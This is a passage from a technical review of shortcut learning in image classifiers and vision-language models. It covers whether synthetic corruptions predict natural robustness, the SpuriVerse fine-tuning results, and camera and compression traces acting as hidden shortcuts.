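Training on generated images of other changes can also help models handle real ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses a generator to apply a change, such as a new style, in gradual steps. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on an equal mix of these images and ImageNet photographs became more accurate on a real dataset with similar changes, without losing much accuracy on ImageNet.

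Natural counterexamples are sometimes too rare for a test, so a developer may use generated ones, but a network might do well on these only because it has become used to the generator that made its training images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using one generator for training and an independent one for testing. The classifiers detected fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers changed the view in each test image and counted how often the prediction changed. This rate rose with the strength of the correlation between view and fluid in the training data, while the rate for ordinary random edits stayed flat. Training on edited images made predictions less likely to change with the view, without making the classifier worse at its task. An independent generator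 makes this evidence more convincing, but the two generators may still share errors that a real X-ray would not contain.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural changes?

Researchers have studied a similar question for *corruptions*, which are changes such as noise, blur or low contrast. A program can apply these to any labelled photograph, whereas collecting and labelling naturally blurred photographs is expensive. In early work, Taori and colleagues (2020) concluded that robustness to synthetic changes often failed to carry over to natural ones.

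Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the answer depends on which corruptions the test includes. They measured robustness as the loss of accuracy,

R = accuracy on ordinary test images − accuracy on changed images,

and calculated it for 21 ImageNet models on both synthetic corruptions and five natural test sets. One of these is ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles, on varied backgrounds and from different viewpoints.

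They first sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to how well training on one protected a network against another. Most of the categories are intuitive: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour. The models' losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 if they came from different ones. A model that handles blur well may therefore be no better than others with unusual colours.

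This explains why some synthetic tests predict natural robustness poorly. Tests with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural test sets, compared with 0.72 for one corruption from each category and 0.75 for three from each. ImageNet-C, the usual test set of 15 corruptions, averaged 0.70. Its scores correlated well with those on ImageNet-V2 (0.86), which was collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, but poorly with those on artistic renditions (0.57).

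Even a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation between models. It also does not show that training on corruptions causes natural robustness, because some of the 21 models were trained on far more images than others, which could have helped on both kinds of test.

More recent evidence is mixed. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, on street scenes with synthetic corruptions and on photographs taken in bad weather. The average results were strongly correlated. Rain, fog and darkness are fairly close to their synthetic versions, so this may be an easy case. *CNS-Bench* reports that the ranking of models can change with the strength of the same corruption, such as low contrast, and that a single average hides this.

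These studies support testing for shortcuts with many types of edit rather than many versions of one. Testing a bird classifier on twenty new lake backgrounds may reveal less than testing it on one lake, one watermark and one change of colour. The studies don't show that the classifier would ignore a natural shortcut, because a corruption usually makes the object harder to see, while a shortcut suggests the wrong label.

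### Can a model learn to avoid shortcuts in general?

If a model trained against many artificial shortcuts learned to avoid new ones, nobody would have to name every bias type in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They built their benchmark from mistakes on real photographs:

1. *Collect mistakes.* GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
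2. *Find likely shortcuts.* GPT-4o judged that a misleading feature explained 1,717 of the mistakes. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. An umbrella, for example, can lead a model to answer that it is raining when the sun is visibly shining.
3. *Generate two sets of pictures.* For each case, Stable Diffusion made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
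4. *Check the explanation.* A case stayed in the benchmark if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 types of shortcut, each with one real photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, none newer than the first half of 2025. On the real photographs, the best models answered 37.9% of questions correctly, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the real photographs were low partly because the researchers chose only photographs that GPT-4o had already failed on, and other models often make the same mistakes. Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%.

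Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, on some types of shortcut and tested them on photographs with other types. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Unseen shortcuts, Qwen | Unseen shortcuts, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 41.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
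| Ordinary photographs | 34.4 | 48.8 | 79.8 | 71.2 |
| Photographs with shortcuts | 45.6 | 59.2 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 78.4 | 80.0 | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary photographs | 64.8 | 71.2 | 74.5 | 64.7 |

Training on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on real photographs with shortcuts it had not seen. The generated pictures may have worked better than real photographs with shortcuts because there were ten times as many of them. But a similarly large set of ordinary photographs did not help Qwen at all, so quantity alone was not enough. The test set has only about 25 photographs, so each one counts for four percentage points, but the gain is far larger than that.

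The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions suggests a less favourable explanation, which is that the models may have learned to avoid obvious clues in general. The most obvious clue led to a wrong answer in every generated training picture. Avoiding such clues would help on the test photographs and hurt wherever the obvious answer is correct. In Alavi's linear model, a feature that agrees with the label less than half the time gets a negative weight, so it counts as evidence against the label it indicates. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of shortcut pictures in training, larger shares raised accuracy on unseen shortcuts and lowered it on ordinary questions, as expected under this explanation. A fairer version of bias-type augmentation would train equally on pictures with and without the misleading feature, both of which the researchers had already generated.

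Alavi found no such transfer in small image classifiers, where randomizing four of eight shortcuts gave no protection against the other four. Several differences could explain this. Alavi's networks learned from scratch to recognize animals in tiny pictures and saw only four kinds of edit, while the vision-language models could already recognize most objects and trained on dozens of shortcuts. The unseen shortcuts in SpuriVerse also partly resembled the training ones. All 124 types fall into six broad categories, and two of these, objects that usually occur together and objects that dominate the picture, make up 70% of the benchmark, so a random split puts examples of both into the training set.

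Alavi's test on text falls between the two results. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 12 kinds of rewriting, then tested them on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts in this task. Using all 12 kinds raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, slightly more than any method that selected among them. When edits are safe and easy to make, using all of them may be better than trying to find the important ones.

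### Shortcuts that nobody thought to render

Some shortcuts are invisible to people, so nobody would think to list them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces come from JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, as well as from the camera model, aperture and exposure time.

These traces can predict the subject of a photograph. Among about 40 million web images that still had their camera data, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. The correlations in ImageNet are weak. Cramér's V, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 if one determines the other, was 0.047 between class and JPEG settings in the version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger version with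 about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

To test the cause, Stojnić and colleagues added a confound to ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings and recompressed a chosen share of its images with that combination. The remaining images received random settings. As the share with class-specific settings grew, a ResNet-50 relied more on compression and less on image content. Its accuracy rose on test images with the same link between class and settings, and fell on the original test images. When the link was weak, accuracy on the original images did not fall noticeably. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and camera model, although the researchers had changed neither.

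Protection also extended to traces that the training did not specifically target. Training with colour jitter, blur and greyscale together greatly reduced sensitivity to all the traces. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. In another experiment, the researchers added one layer to existing networks and trained it to hide the JPEG settings, which also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Accuracy on changed images improved most for the networks that had been most sensitive, but sometimes fell for others, such as DINOv2.

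Stojnić and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole effect, where removing one shortcut strengthened another. The two findings are compatible if transfer depends on how similar the shortcuts are. Compression, resizing and sharpening all change fine detail, so an edit that makes fine detail less useful weakens all three shortcuts. A background and a watermark share no such feature. Laugros and colleagues found the same pattern in corruptions, where robustness carried over within a category but hardly at all between categories.

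Camera traces also complicate background swaps. If most photographs of waterbirds are taken with long lenses and most photographs of landbirds are not, pasting a duck onto a forest removes the lake but keeps the lens's trace on the duck. Generated images may not solve this problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network only on images from a generator, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs, apparently because the generator had learned to reproduce the traces that go with each subject.

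### Why natural photographs are harder

Natural correlations are often weaker than artificial ones. In Alavi's linear model, a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, while one that agrees 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Removing the weaker background cue changes few predictions. The values of K for Dollar Street and NICO++ fit this explanation, since reweighting the groups helped little on the hardest images. A method that does best on Waterbirds because it removes a strong shortcut may have nothing to remove in datasets like these, and may do worse than one that learns the classes better.

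The number of training images in a benchmark can alone make a method look more or less useful. In the *Colored MNIST* results in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), standard training scored 13 points below a network that saw only grey digits when both had 500 training images, and three points below it with 2,000.

Natural photographs also tend to differ in many attributes at once. A dog on a shelf differs from a dog on a bench in background, lighting, distance, pose and camera. Suppose five independent attributes each agree with the label 65% of the time. Each has a weight of 0.62, but together they reach 3.10, more than the single background that agrees 95% of the time. Randomizing one of them would lower the total by a fifth, and a test that reversed one at a time would reveal little of the problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* draws a similar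 distinction. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between training and test, which suits methods that use group labels. In other benchmarks, the changes are subtle and spread over many dimensions, and the conditions under which an algorithm can find and remove the signal may not hold.

The boundary between core and spurious features is also less clear in natural photographs. In Waterbirds, a mask separates the bird from the background, and the label depends on the bird alone. In SpuriVerse, a person walking with ski poles can lead a model to answer that the person is skiing. The poles are good evidence of skiing in most photographs, so a model that ignored them would often be wrong. To answer correctly, a model has to combine the poles with other evidence in the picture, such as whether the person is wearing skis, and randomizing the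 poles would not teach it to do so.
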